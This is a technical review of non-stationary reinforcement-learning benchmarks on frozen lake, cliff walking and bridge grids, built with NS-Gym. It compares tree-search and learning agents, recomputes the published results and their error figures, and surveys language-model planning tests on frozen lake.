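| Notification of the change | New value of p | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Detect the change, estimate p, replan |
| Yes | No | Estimate p, replan |
| Yes | Yes | Replan |

The remaining combination, a new value without a notification, is almost the same as the last row, because the agent can detect the change by comparing the new value with the old one.

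Detection takes time even in an easy case. Suppose the agent knows that p is either still 0.7 or has dropped to 0.4. Each slip doubles the odds that the ice has changed, since slips are twice as common at 0.4, and each move that goes as intended multiplies the odds by 4/7. On the new ice, the odds take about 16 moves on average to rise twentyfold, while the shortest route to the goal takes six. Evidence builds up even more slowly in the starting corner. If the agent presses left there, it stays in place whether the move succeeds or it slips upward, so it cannot tell which happened.

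An agent that is notified of a change without being given the new value can skip this stage, but it still has to estimate p. After 24 moves its estimate has a standard error of 0.1, and halving that error takes 96 moves in total, almost a whole episode. These figures assume the agent knows that the slip rule is the same everywhere. If it treats each action in each cell separately, it has to learn 44 sets of probabilities.

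Replanning is the easiest task on a board this small. With no discount or step limit, the best policies for p = 0.7 and p = 0.4 differ only in cell 6, and a computer finds either almost instantly. The lake therefore tests quick replanning only if the experimenter restricts the agent's computing time or method. Keplinger and colleagues do this with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. After each notification, the agent has 0.4 seconds to collect data from the new model and adjust the network.

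Testing the same agent at all three levels would show how much it loses by having to detect the change and how much by having to estimate it. Keplinger and colleagues' results tables compare only two conditions, one without notification and one with both notification and an up-to-date model. If an agent does better in the second, the tables do not show which kind of information helped. The condition without notification also does not test detection for most of the agents, because all except ADA-MCTS, which learns from experience, keep using their original model or policy. These agents' scores measure how well that outdated model or policy works after the change.

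### Where earlier work fits

In some of the earliest work in this scheme, the agent gets no information about changes. Keplinger and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Garivier and Moulines on bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and has no position on a board. The rewards stay the same for a while, then change at times the agent does not know.

Luo and colleagues tell the agent that the ground has changed but not what the new probabilities are. They argue that an agent in a complex real environment rarely knows the current conditions, though an anomaly detector might alert it to a change. Their agent can learn over several episodes on the changed ground, so it doesn't have to adapt within a single crossing. It updates its model every five episodes once it has recorded at least 50 moves.

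Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, study one change that the agent knows about in full. Their concern is the delay before a new policy is ready. In experiments with a pole balanced on a cart, updating a trained Q-network took 430 seconds and updating AlphaZero took almost nine hours. Their planner combines the old policy's estimate for each action with a fresh search:

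score(a) = α × old estimate(a) + (1 − α) × search estimate(a)

With α = 1 the agent relies entirely on what it learned before the change, and with α = 0 it relies entirely on the search. Another test added small random errors to the planner's updated model, so that it knew the new values only approximately.

| Work | What changes | How it changes | Notification | New values known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
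| Garivier and Moulines | Rewards | Jumps at unknown times | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Transition probabilities | One jump | Yes | No |
| Pettet and colleagues | Transition probabilities | One jump | Yes | Yes |
| Lecarpentier and Rachelson | Transition probabilities, and rewards in the general theory | Gradually, at a limited speed | Yes | Current values only |

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's agent has the most information about the present, because it gets a new snapshot before every move. On the lake, where p changes only once, an agent with such a snapshot could do well without being able to prepare for further change.

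### How NS-Gym builds a test

NS-Gym makes an existing Gymnasium environment change over time with two functions. A scheduler determines at each step whether a parameter should change, and an update function calculates the new value. In the lake example, the scheduler would trigger once, after the first move, and the update function would lower p to 0.4.

Because the two functions are separate, an experimenter can vary the timing of changes and keep their size the same, or the reverse. The built-in schedulers trigger at every step, at chosen steps, periodically or at random. The update functions include fixed increments and random walks, some with a limit on the total change or its speed.

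Two switches control what the agent is told. With both on, each observation contains the agent's position, the time, a flag for each quantity that has changed, and the size of the change. With the second switch off, the reported size is 0 even when the flag marks a change, as Keplinger and colleagues show in the documentation for version 1.1.0.

The reported size of a change can also be ambiguous, because for a set of probabilities NS-Gym reports a Wasserstein distance, which is never negative. A fall in p from 0.7 to 0.4 gives the same distance as a rise from 0.7 to 1, so the agent cannot tell from the distance alone whether the ice has become more or less slippery.

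The agent plans using a copy of the environment that does not change over time, but makes its real moves in the changing environment. The copy has the current probabilities if the experimenter has allowed detailed notifications, and the original ones otherwise. The agent can simulate as many moves in the copy as its computing budget allows, but it cannot find out what will change next.

Keplinger and colleagues used these settings for the three grids:

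| | Frozen lake | Cliff walking | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single change, first move | p = 0.7 | p = 1 | p = 0.7 |
| Single change, later moves | p = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | p = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | p = 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 |
| Continuous change, starting from p = 1 | p falls by 0.2 at each of the first three moves, to 0.4 | p falls by 0.02 at each of the first ten moves, to 0.8 | p falls by 0.1 at every move |
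| Step limit | 100 | 200 | 200 |

A final value of 0.8 means the ground ends up less slippery than it started on the lake and the bridge, but more slippery on the cliff. "Continuous" change is brief on two of the grids. On the lake it ends after three moves, when the agent is still at least three moves from the goal.

### Measuring how much a change matters

One way to measure adaptation is regret. After a change, the regret of a policy π is

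regret(π) = (return of the best policy for the new environment) − (return of π in the new environment).

Keplinger and colleagues note that the best new policy is usually unknown, so NS-Gym offers two substitutes. On small grids the best policy can be calculated, so regret can be too. The table gives the results for three policies on the 4 × 4 lake, with no discount or step limit. The "fast" policy is the best one for p = 0.7, except that from cell 8 it moves right towards cell 9, at the risk of slipping into the hole below.

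| Policy | Return at p = 0.7 | Return at p = 0.4 | Change in return | Regret at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for p = 0.7 | 0.987 | 0.805 | −0.182 | 0.048 |
| Fast | 0.769 | 0.303 | −0.466 | 0.550 |
| Best for p = 0.4 | 0.969 | 0.853 | −0.116 | 0 |

An agent that keeps following the best policy for the old ice after the change loses less than five percentage points of success, so detecting the change, estimating it and replanning could recover no more than that. The fast policy leaves far more room for improvement. The value of adapting therefore depends heavily on which policy the agent was following before.

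The first of NS-Gym's substitutes, which Keplinger and colleagues call ensemble regret, is the average change in return between the old and new environments for a set of policies that worked well in the old one. For the first two policies in the table, the average is −0.324. This measure combines losses from failing to adapt with losses that no adaptation can recover. Even the best policy for the new ice loses 0.116 because the new ice is more dangerous. The result also depends on which policies the experimenter includes.

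The step limit can even make more slippery ice look like an improvement. The best policy for p = 0.7 relies on slips, so it crosses faster when they are more common. Its success rate within 100 moves rises from just under 0.6 on the old ice to about 0.7 on the new.

The other substitute involves no policies at all. It is the largest difference between the old and new transition probabilities, over every cell s, action a and next cell s′:

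d = max |P_new(s′ | s, a) − P_old(s′ | s, a)|

When p, the probability of reaching the intended cell, falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the probability of slipping to each side rises by 0.15. The largest change is 0.3. Pettet and colleagues instead add the three changes for each action, which gives 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.6.

Neither number measures how much the change will hurt the agent. For the action "up", the largest difference is 0.3 in both cell 1 and cell 6 of the lake. Cell 1 is in the top row, so the agent stays in that row whether or not it slips, and its risk of falling is zero before and after the change. Cell 6 has a hole on either side, and the risk there rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the values of the neighbouring cells stayed as they were on the old ice, the value of "up" would remain 0.987 in cell 1 but drop from 0.69 to 0.39 in cell 6.

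The measure also doesn't distinguish changes that help the agent from changes that hurt it. Keplinger and colleagues list the same difference, 0.1, for a lake where p goes from 0.7 to 0.6 and one where it goes from 0.7 to 0.8. At p = 0.4 they list 0.6 for the cliff, twice the figure for the lake, but only because p starts at 1 on the cliff and at 0.7 on the lake.

Pettet and colleagues prove a connection between the size of a change and its effect. If η is the largest total difference for any action, R the largest reward or penalty and γ the discount factor, the best achievable value of an action can change by at most

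γηR / (1 − γ)².

They acknowledge that the bound is loose. With their discount factor of 0.99 and the lake example's η of 0.6, the bound is 5,940, although no value on the default lake can change by more than 1. The theorem guarantees that the old values stay nearly correct after a small enough change, but it gives no useful estimate for changes as large as those in these experiments.

### A change after the first move

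In all of Keplinger and colleagues' single-change tests on the grids, the change comes after the first move, so the agent has almost no experience of the old conditions in that episode. It effectively starts with the wrong model of an unchanging grid. Such a test can show whether the agent corrects a wrong model, but not whether it can detect that its own recent experience no longer applies.

The timing also keeps the agent out of a bad position when the change comes. After one move on the lake, it is in cell 0, 1 or 4, where it can still choose a cautious route. If the change came halfway across, the agent could be in cell 10, already committed to a route that made sense when the ice was less slippery.

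The toolkit can change the environment late in an episode. In one documentation example, p drops to zero just before the agent reaches the goal. If the agent is in cell 14, beside the goal, and slips equally often to either side, pressing "right" now moves it up to cell 10 or leaves it where it is, but never takes it into the goal. Pressing "down" reaches the goal half the time. An agent that had been heading straight for the goal would have to switch from "right" to "down" at once, while one following the careful policy would already be pressing "down".

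A single lasting change does not test recovery. If the ice became slippery for ten moves and then firm again, an agent that had learned to be cautious would have to unlearn that caution. According to AAMAS's *Competitions*, entrants in a contest built on NS-Gym for the 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents had to design agents that could detect changes, adapt to them and recover from them.

Testing for false alarms requires a separate setting in which nothing changes. If the ground gets worse in every test, an agent that always assumes it has become worse may look adaptable. Luo and colleagues report results for one setting without a change, the bridge at p = 0.7, but none for the lake or the cliff. Keplinger and colleagues' single-change settings for the grids don't include one.

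## How planning agents have scored on the three grids

In 2024, Luo and colleagues published the first comparison of planners on all three grids. On their boards, p starts at 0.7 and changes once, to a value between 0.4 and 1. The main planner they tested was their own, ADA-MCTS, which plans for the worst case only where it has not yet learned how the changed board behaves.

### How ADA-MCTS decides when to be cautious

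ADA-MCTS distinguishes uncertainty due to lack of data from uncertainty due to inherent randomness. An agent that has tried to move right only twice since the change has little data on how often it slips. After a thousand tries, it may have correctly estimated that p is 0.4, but it still cannot predict where its next move will take it.

The agent estimates both with a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its weights instead of a fixed number. It draws N sets of weights, and set i predicts an average landing position μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² around it. For a given action in a given cell,

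lack of data = Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)² / (N − 1)

inherent randomness = (σ₁² + … + σ_N²) / N

where μ̄ is the mean of the N predicted positions. The first number is large when the sampled networks disagree, which happens where the agent has seen little. The second is noisy for any single action, so the agent averages it over many cells and actions.

The agent then plans and learns as follows:

1. When it learns that the ground has changed, it copies the network that described the old ground and starts adapting the copy.
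2. Before each move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. Whenever a simulated move needs a landing cell, the agent compares both kinds of uncertainty in the new model with those in the old one.
3. If the lack of data has grown by no more than 0.02 and the inherent randomness has not grown at all, it draws the landing cell from the new model.
4. Otherwise it takes the worst cell that the action could lead to under the old model, and treats that outcome as certain.
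5. It makes the best move, records the result and retrains the copy from time to time.

Step 4 is more pessimistic than the rule in RATS, which limits how much probability can move to the worst cell. In cell 10 of the small lake, a cautious ADA-MCTS simulation of "down" always ends in the hole, even if the real risk is one in a thousand.

On the lake and the cliff, away from the walls, the zero threshold in step 3 would keep an agent with accurate estimates in the cautious mode whenever the ground has become more slippery, a consequence that Luo and colleagues do not discuss. The variance of the landing position there is 0.51 at p = 0.7 and 0.84 at p = 0.4. The agent could switch to normal planning only at p = 0.8, 0.9 or 1.

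The paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, is consistent with this. On very slippery lakes and cliffs, a version that always plans for the worst and learns nothing also did far better than plain MCTS. The full method outperformed that version only as the ground became less slippery. So most of the gain on slippery ground seems to come from planning for the worst, and learning seems to help mainly when that caution is no longer needed.

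### The 2024 results

The table gives average discounted returns for four of the values of p. "Old model" means the agent planned with an estimate of the ground before the change, and "true model" means it received the new probabilities.

| Grid | p | MCTS, old model | RATS, old model | ADA-MCTS | RATS, true model | MCTS, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | 0.4 | −0.518 | 0.630 | 0.778 | 0.650 | 0.629 |
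| | 0.6 | −0.292 | 0.607 | 0.830 | 0.670 | 0.342 |
| | 0.9 | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.883 | 0.614 | 0.564 |
| | 1 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.951 |
| Frozen lake | 0.4 | −0.892 | 0.225 | 0.426 | 0.401 | −0.882 |
| | 0.6 | −0.302 | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.370 | −0.497 |
| | 0.9 | 0.392 | 0.169 | 0.490 | 0.146 | 0.689 |
| | 1 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.782 | 0.889 | 0.988 |
| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.707 | −0.684 | −0.642 | −0.660 | −0.697 |
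| | 0.6 | −0.384 | −0.512 | −0.429 | −0.563 | −0.458 |
| | 0.9 | 0.135 | −0.044 | 0.109 | −0.071 | 0.245 |
| | 1 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 0.183 | 0.000 | 0.729 |

Cautious search gains most on cliff walking and on very slippery ice. It gains almost nothing on the bridge and loses heavily on firm ground, where ADA-MCTS earns 0.183 and plain MCTS earns 0.729. With that board's discount of 0.9, an agent would earn 0.183 if it reached the goal on about the sixteenth move instead of the third, or if it crossed in three moves but only in a quarter of its episodes.

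Luo and colleagues write that ADA-MCTS beats RATS "in all but one experiment" even when RATS has the true model. Their table shows two exceptions, cliff walking and frozen lake, both at p = 1. RATS with only the old model also outscores ADA-MCTS on frozen lake at p = 0.6. Among the agents that did not receive the new probabilities, ADA-MCTS has the highest score in 11 of the 18 settings, ties in one and loses in six.

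Several of ADA-MCTS's leads are small enough to be chance. The published standard errors for MCTS on the frozen lake are between 0.10 and 0.22, which is what about 20 episodes would produce if reaching the goal scores 1 and falling scores −1. At p = 0.4, ADA-MCTS leads RATS with the true model by 0.025, with a standard error of 0.20 on the difference. Its lead over MCTS at the same p is 1.3, which is too large to be chance. On the cliff, where the standard errors are much smaller, ADA-MCTS is clearly ahead of both rivals from p = 0.4 to 0.9.

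MCTS scored poorly on slippery ice even with the true model. At p = 0.4 it averaged −0.882 with that model and −0.892 with the old one, so the change in the environment explains little of the result. An agent that stayed in the top row would have scored 0. The likely cause is that MCTS finishes each simulation with random moves, which end in a hole about 99 times in 100 on this map, so nearly every position gets a very low estimated value. RATS searched only three moves ahead (a deeper search took hours per decision), so dangers further off did not affect its choices.

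RATS has a different problem. It evidently lost points by being slow, not by falling, and it lost more as the ice got firmer. With an exact model of the old ice, it scored 0.514 at p = 0.8, 0.169 at p = 0.9 and 0 at p = 1. These scores fit the careful policy, which waits for slips. That policy takes four times as long on average to reach cell 9 at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.8, and it never gets there on firm ice. MCTS scored 0.988 in every episode on firm ice, which suggests a discount of about 0.998 per move, so a goal reached after 330 moves would count as about 0.52. The error of 0.06 at p = 0.8 is also too small for even one fall in 20 episodes.

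### Combining an old policy with a new search

The policy-augmented search of Pettet and colleagues, called PA-MCTS, mixes an old policy's values, with weight α, and the results of a fresh search on the new ground. They prove that it picks the best action if

αε + (1 − α)δ ≤ ψ/2,

where ε is the largest error in the old values, δ is the largest error in the search results, and ψ is the gap between the best action and the second best. In cell 10 of the small lake at p = 0.7, "left" beats "down" by only 0.09, so the weighted error would have to stay below 0.045. The condition guarantees a good choice where one action is much better than the rest, but not where two are close.

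To choose α, the agent tries several values in short searches on a simulator of the new environment and keeps the one that yields the highest reward. In cliff walking with slippery ground, it always chose α = 0, so its scores were identical to those of plain MCTS.

The lake in this experiment was not the standard one. It had nine cells, with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite corner, and two holes:

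```
S H F
F F F
H F G
```

This map has a safe route at every slip rate. The agent presses left at the start and up in the cell below the start, until slips carry it to the centre. From there it presses down, and then towards the goal. No slip on this route can reach a hole, so the highest possible success rate without a step limit is 1. A score of 0.936 at p = 1/3 on this map is therefore possible, even though the maximum on the standard map is 14/17.

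| p | Old policy alone | MCTS | PA-MCTS | Average moves on the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.830 | 0.806 | 0.830 | 159 |
| 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.560 | 0.587 | 40 |
| 0.433 | 0.260 | 0.764 | 0.796 | 23 |
| 0.333 | 0.120 | 0.866 | 0.936 | 21 |

The first three columns of scores come from Pettet and colleagues, and the last column comes from solving one equation per cell. MCTS and PA-MCTS both do worst at p = 0.633 and improve as the ice gets more slippery than that, probably because slips make the safe route faster and easier for a search to find. At p = 0.633, PA-MCTS fails in four out of ten episodes on a board that an agent can cross without risk in about 40 moves. PA-MCTS beats MCTS by well more than the error only at p = 1/3.

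### Six agents in NS-Gym

Keplinger and colleagues ran MCTS, RATS, ADA-MCTS and PA-MCTS. They also ran AlphaZero and DDQN, which Luo and colleagues had not tested. DDQN does not search. In the results below, the ground changed once, after the first move, and the agents were not notified. The scores are undiscounted, and the PA-MCTS column is for α = 0.5.

| Grid | p after the change | MCTS | AlphaZero | DDQN | PA-MCTS | ADA-MCTS | RATS |
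|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.4 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.82 | −0.20 | −0.54 | −0.98 |
| | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.58 | −0.78 | 0.46 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.92 | −0.72 | 0.72 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Frozen lake | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Cliff walking | 0.4 | −1,594 | −544 | −1,743 | −478 | −1,503 | −778 |
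| | 0.6 | −1,217 | 7 | −1,018 | −375 | −1,020 | −315 |
| | 0.8 | −774 | 64 | −287 | −54 | −524 | −232 |

AlphaZero leads in most of the bridge and cliff settings but is among the weakest agents on frozen lake, where RATS and ADA-MCTS do best.

Cliff walking scores depend mostly on how often the agent falls. At p = 0.4, MCTS scored −1,594, which implies at least 14 falls per episode. By the same arithmetic, DDQN fell at least 15 times per episode, ADA-MCTS at least 13, RATS at least five and AlphaZero at least three. At p = 0.8, AlphaZero scored 64, not far below 88, the best return on firm ground.

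The cliff walking score of −477.50 for PA-MCTS with α = 0.5 at p = 0.4 looks like a copying error. PA-MCTS with α = 0.75 has the same score at p = 0.6, and the errors on the two scores differ by 0.01. At p = 0.4 the other two weights gave −1,572 and −1,382, so −477.50 is implausible for the weight between them. If the figure is wrong, AlphaZero leads in all three cliff settings.

On frozen lake, the scores can be compared with the best possible success rate without a step limit.

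| p after the change | Best score | Ceiling without a step limit | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 (ADA-MCTS) | 0.853 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 (RATS) | 0.961 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 (RATS) | 0.997 | 0.39 |

AlphaZero must have played this map badly from the start, so its low scores do not show a failure to adapt. It trained on ice with p = 0.7, and although the change to 0.8 made the task easier, it still reached the goal in only 39 per cent of episodes.

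ADA-MCTS's score of 0.67 at p = 0.4 does not prove that it adapted. After that change, the best policy for the old ice would still succeed within 100 moves in about 70 per cent of episodes without adapting at all, and no agent in the comparison did better.

The 0.97 for RATS at p = 0.8 seems too high for a 100-step limit. Working backwards from the last move, as on the default ice, shows that no policy has an expected score above about 0.93. RATS also averaged 0.97 in the runs with notification, and even the best possible agent under that limit would score this high in both sets of 100 episodes only about 1% of the time. A policy that waits for slips would reach such scores with more time, so the RATS episodes may have run longer than the published limit.

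### What notification changed

Keplinger and colleagues' tables for continuous change on the three grids allow 21 comparisons between an agent with notification and the same agent without it, counting each weight of PA-MCTS separately. The notified agent did better in nine, worse in nine and equally well in three. These results do not support their conclusion that notification generally improves performance when the environment keeps changing.

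With a single change, the effects are large but mixed. RATS rose from −0.98 to 0.34 on the bridge at p = 0.4, the best score in that setting. DDQN used its 0.4 seconds after the notification to retrain, and its success rate on the lake at p = 0.8 fell from 0.91 to 0.53. On the cliff at p = 0.4, the same retraining roughly halved its losses, from −1,743 to −913. The brief retraining evidently improved a policy trained without slips but damaged one that already handled them.

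### Recomputing the error figures

Keplinger and colleagues report a standard error for every average, but the errors do not all follow the same formula. A standard error is the standard deviation (spread) of single-episode outcomes divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

- MCTS on the bridge at p = 0.4 averaged −0.58. If every episode ended in a goal or a fall, that is 21 goals and 79 falls in 100 episodes, with a spread of 0.81. The published error is 0.47, which is 0.81/√3. For 100 episodes it should be 0.08.
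- AlphaZero on the lake at p = 0.6 averaged 0.25, so the spread is 0.43. The published error is 0.04, which is 0.43/√100.

The errors reported for MCTS and DDQN on the bridge in the single-change runs, and for MCTS on the lake, all fit a standard deviation divided by √3. The errors for PA-MCTS on the bridge fit division by about 3, and those for RATS and ADA-MCTS on the lake fit division by about 10. The bridge averages cannot come from three episodes, because three outcomes of +1 or −1 can only average −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. Over 100 episodes, the average is always an even number of hundredths, as is every bridge score for MCTS, AlphaZero, DDQN and PA-MCTS. All the agents therefore probably played 100 episodes, so the errors that fit division by √3 would overstate the uncertainty about sixfold, and those that fit division by 3 about threefold.

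With errors recomputed for 100 episodes, RATS clearly outperforms DDQN on the lake at p = 0.6, where its lead of 0.22 is almost four times the error of the difference. At p = 0.4, ADA-MCTS leads RATS by 0.07, which is about equal to the error, so either may be better. At p = 0.8, the gap of 0.06 between RATS and DDQN could also be due to chance.

On the bridge, AlphaZero is clearly ahead of MCTS at p = 0.6 and 0.8, but it leads the best version of PA-MCTS by 0.12 at both settings, which is less than twice the error. At p = 0.4 it trails two of the three versions, again by less than the noise. Most of the gaps on the cliff are too wide for any reasonable correction to change the order. For example, AlphaZero's score of 64 at p = 0.8 is higher than the best PA-MCTS score by about eight times the error.

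### Why the rankings reverse

ADA-MCTS is the strongest agent on slippery cliffs in the 2024 results but one of the weakest in the 2025 results. The two experiments have almost nothing in common except the names of the grids and the three-move search depth of RATS.

| | Luo and colleagues | Keplinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff before the change | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
| Slips on the cliff | Sideways only | Sideways and backwards |
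| Falling into a hole on the lake | Penalty | 0 |
| Return | Discounted | Undiscounted |
| Simulations per move for ADA-MCTS | 30,000 on every grid | 100 on the lake, 3,000 on the cliff and bridge |
| Step limit | None stated | 100 on the lake, 200 on the cliff and bridge |

The slip rule matters most on the cliff. When slips only go sideways, a safe crossing exists, and a planner that assumes the worst will favour it. When slips can go backward, the planner finds a possible fall after every action, so assuming the worst no longer helps it choose between them. Each fall also returns it to the most dangerous cell on the grid.

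The starting value may also matter. ADA-MCTS looks for the worst outcome among the cells that are possible under its old model. If that model describes completely firm ground, the only possible outcome is the intended one, and assuming the worst makes no difference. This could be part of the reason ADA-MCTS fell about as often as plain MCTS, but not all of it, because ADA-MCTS succeeded in 59 per cent of episodes on a lake that also started firm and became slippery over three moves.

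On frozen lake, the two sets of results agree better when compared as success rates than as raw scores. If a fall scores −1 in the 2024 version, every episode ends in a goal or a hole, and the discount is negligible, an average score of x means a success rate of (1 + x)/2. On these assumptions, MCTS with the old model succeeds in 5, 35 and 50 per cent of episodes at p = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 11, 25 and 53 per cent in NS-Gym. ADA-MCTS succeeds in 71 per cent at p = 0.4, compared with 67 per cent in NS-Gym.

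The conversion is unreliable for RATS at p = 0.8, where the discount is not negligible. A policy that takes hundreds of moves to reach the goal scores about 0.5 in the table with a discount and 1 in the table without. ADA-MCTS's result at p = 0.8 changes in the opposite direction, from a converted success rate of 76 per cent to 49 per cent in NS-Gym, where it ran 300 times fewer simulations per move.

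### Newer planners and newer uses of NS-Gym

Later work on robust search mainly addresses errors in the planner's model, whether or not the environment has changed. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) builds worst-case reasoning into MCTS. For each simulated action, its planner uses the least favourable set of probabilities within a fixed distance of its model. The paper tests three measures of distance, including the Wasserstein distance that RATS uses.

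On frozen lake, the agent planned with a slip probability that differed from the real one. When it planned for 0.3 and the real probability was 0.1, standard search succeeded in 15 per cent of runs and the Wasserstein version in 58 per cent. When the ice was more slippery than planned, with a real probability of 0.5, the success rates were 7 and 20 per cent.

When the slip rate was 0.3 in both planning and execution, so that the agent's model was correct, standard search succeeded in 10 per cent of runs and the best robust version in 35 per cent. Dam and colleagues suggest that planning for the worst encourages more reliable decisions even without a mismatch. As in the 2024 comparison, much of the advantage of cautious search on this grid comes from the poor performance of standard search, and would exist even if the environment had not changed.

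Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, object that this planner's worst-case calculation depends on the total number of states, which makes it impractical for large problems. Their own planner, CAR-MCTS, uses only the outcomes its simulations have reached. It assigns the lowest possible reward to the unexplored probability to get a lower bound on an action's value, and the highest to get an upper bound. It discards an action once another is certain to be better, and can stop searching when only one remains. The bounds are certain to hold if the true model lies within the set of models the planner allows for.

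*Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) compares tree-search methods on another version of the lake, the 4 × 4 map at p = 0.8. The agent can slip in any of the other three directions and has only ten moves per episode. Reaching the goal at time t earns 0.95ᵗ, so even the shortest route, which takes six moves, earns about 0.74. A score of 0.6 would be good in this experiment but poor in NS-Gym.

Researchers have also used NS-Gym beyond the grids. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) used it to weaken the motor in two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, and to change the mass of the cart in a third. At each update, their method picks random states and moves their estimated values towards a neutral baseline, so that old information fades for states the learning agent no longer visits. The method improved on the underlying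 algorithm in all six changing environments they tested. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) recommends NS-Gym for testing agents whose parameters stay frozen and which can adapt only through the experience in their input.

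## Language models tested on frozen lake

Researchers also use frozen lake to test language models, which receive the map as text, and vision-language models, which can receive it as a picture. The model replies with a list of moves and a program carries them out. The score is usually the share of maps on which the agent reaches the goal.

### From a map to a prompt

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, give this example, using the same letters as the standard lake:

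```
H F H
F G H
F F S
```

The model receives a picture of the map, with an elf at the start. It must give the shortest sequence of moves that takes the elf to the goal without stepping into a hole. The correct reply is "left up".

Xu and colleagues trained some models to describe the map before answering, either in letters, as above, or as a list of coordinates. In their two sample replies for this map, the top-right cell is a hole in one description and ice in the other. Both replies still give the right moves, so a correct route does not prove that the model read the whole map correctly.

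Text versions of frozen lake replace the picture with text symbols. In *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), P marks the player, O marks a hole, G marks the goal and an underscore marks plain ice. The prompt includes a warning that the ice may carry the player in an unintended direction, but it doesn't include how often this happens. The model can name several moves in one reply, such as "Left || Up", before it receives the updated map.

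*Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) reverses the task by giving the model a picture and a finished list of moves. The model has to determine whether the moves lead to the goal, into a hole or to a safe cell short of the goal.

### Reading and planning instead of exploring

Unlike an ordinary learning agent, a language model with the whole map in its prompt does not have to explore. If slipping is also off, as in many of these tests, the task is to read the map and find a path. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, solves the problem of finding a path exactly by checking every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on.

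Firm ice also lets the agent walk right past a hole without risk, so a high score on a firm map is no evidence that a model can handle slippery ice.

Some versions make the model explore again by withholding information. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses random maps from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 and replaces the usual symbols with A, B, C and D, so the model can learn which letter marks a hole only by acting. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) removes the rules from the prompt and uses a 3 × 3 map with two holes. In a related maze task, *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) hides the cells of a 19 × 21 grid until the agent discovers them.

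A model could also solve a default map without planning, by repeating a solution it saw during training. Both default maps are in Gymnasium's public code, and online notebooks and textbooks solve the smaller one in full. *RAGEN* describes its grid tasks as having minimal overlap with pretraining data, but it assumes this rather than testing for memorised maps. A direct test would compare scores on the default map with scores on new maps of equal difficulty.

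Most of these studies avoid the problem by generating new maps. Xu and colleagues also made sure that no layout appeared in both the training and test sets, but this offers less protection on the smallest maps. A 3 × 3 map with one start and one goal has at most 9,216 layouts, and they used 1,000 for training. If each layout was equally likely to be chosen, more than half of the 3 × 3 test maps would have a rotated or mirrored copy in the training set. On 6 × 6 maps, which have about 20 trillion layouts, such copies would be extremely rare.

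### Slippery ice and a ten-move limit

*RAGEN* kept the default slip rule, under which one move in three goes as intended, but allowed only ten moves per episode. On the standard 4 × 4 map, that limit would lower the highest achievable success rate from about 74 per cent to about 4 per cent.

Without training on the task, GPT-4o reached the goal in 26.6 per cent of episodes and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, in 23.8 per cent. These scores are far above 4 per cent, so the maps must have been easier than the standard one, probably with shorter routes. Without knowing the best achievable rate on those maps, we cannot tell whether 26.6 per cent is close to it or reflects poor play.

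The study also trained small models by reinforcement learning. In GRPO, one of the algorithms it used, the model attempts each map 16 times, and the program converts the reward r for each attempt into an advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts out of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that map about how to reach the goal. Exploration therefore still matters during training, even though the model is given the map.

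Slipping adds noise to this signal. In one example from *RAGEN*, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a poor move, slipped in a helpful direction and received the full reward. Training on that episode would reinforce the poor choice.

Larger models did only marginally better than small ones on this lake, which the paper attributes to the lack of similar material in their pretraining data. A later experiment by some of the same researchers points to another explanation. In *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), 98 per cent of moves went as intended, again with at most ten moves. The best success rate during training rose steeply with the size of the model:

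| Qwen2.5 model | Best success rate during training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 19.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 36.5% |
| 3 billion | 67.0% |
| 7 billion | 85.0% |

These models were presumably no more familiar with the grids, so the heavy slipping in the first experiment probably hid much of the benefit of model size, although the training settings also differed. In a separate test, *RAGEN-2* raised the randomness from 0 to 100 per cent, and the success rate fell.

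The later experiment also tested training only on the maps where the model's attempts had the most varied rewards. This raised the best result of the 3-billion-parameter model in the table from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent but made almost no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model. The best result of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model rose much more, from 16.0 to 69.5 per cent with text maps and from 19.5 to 79.0 per cent with pictures.

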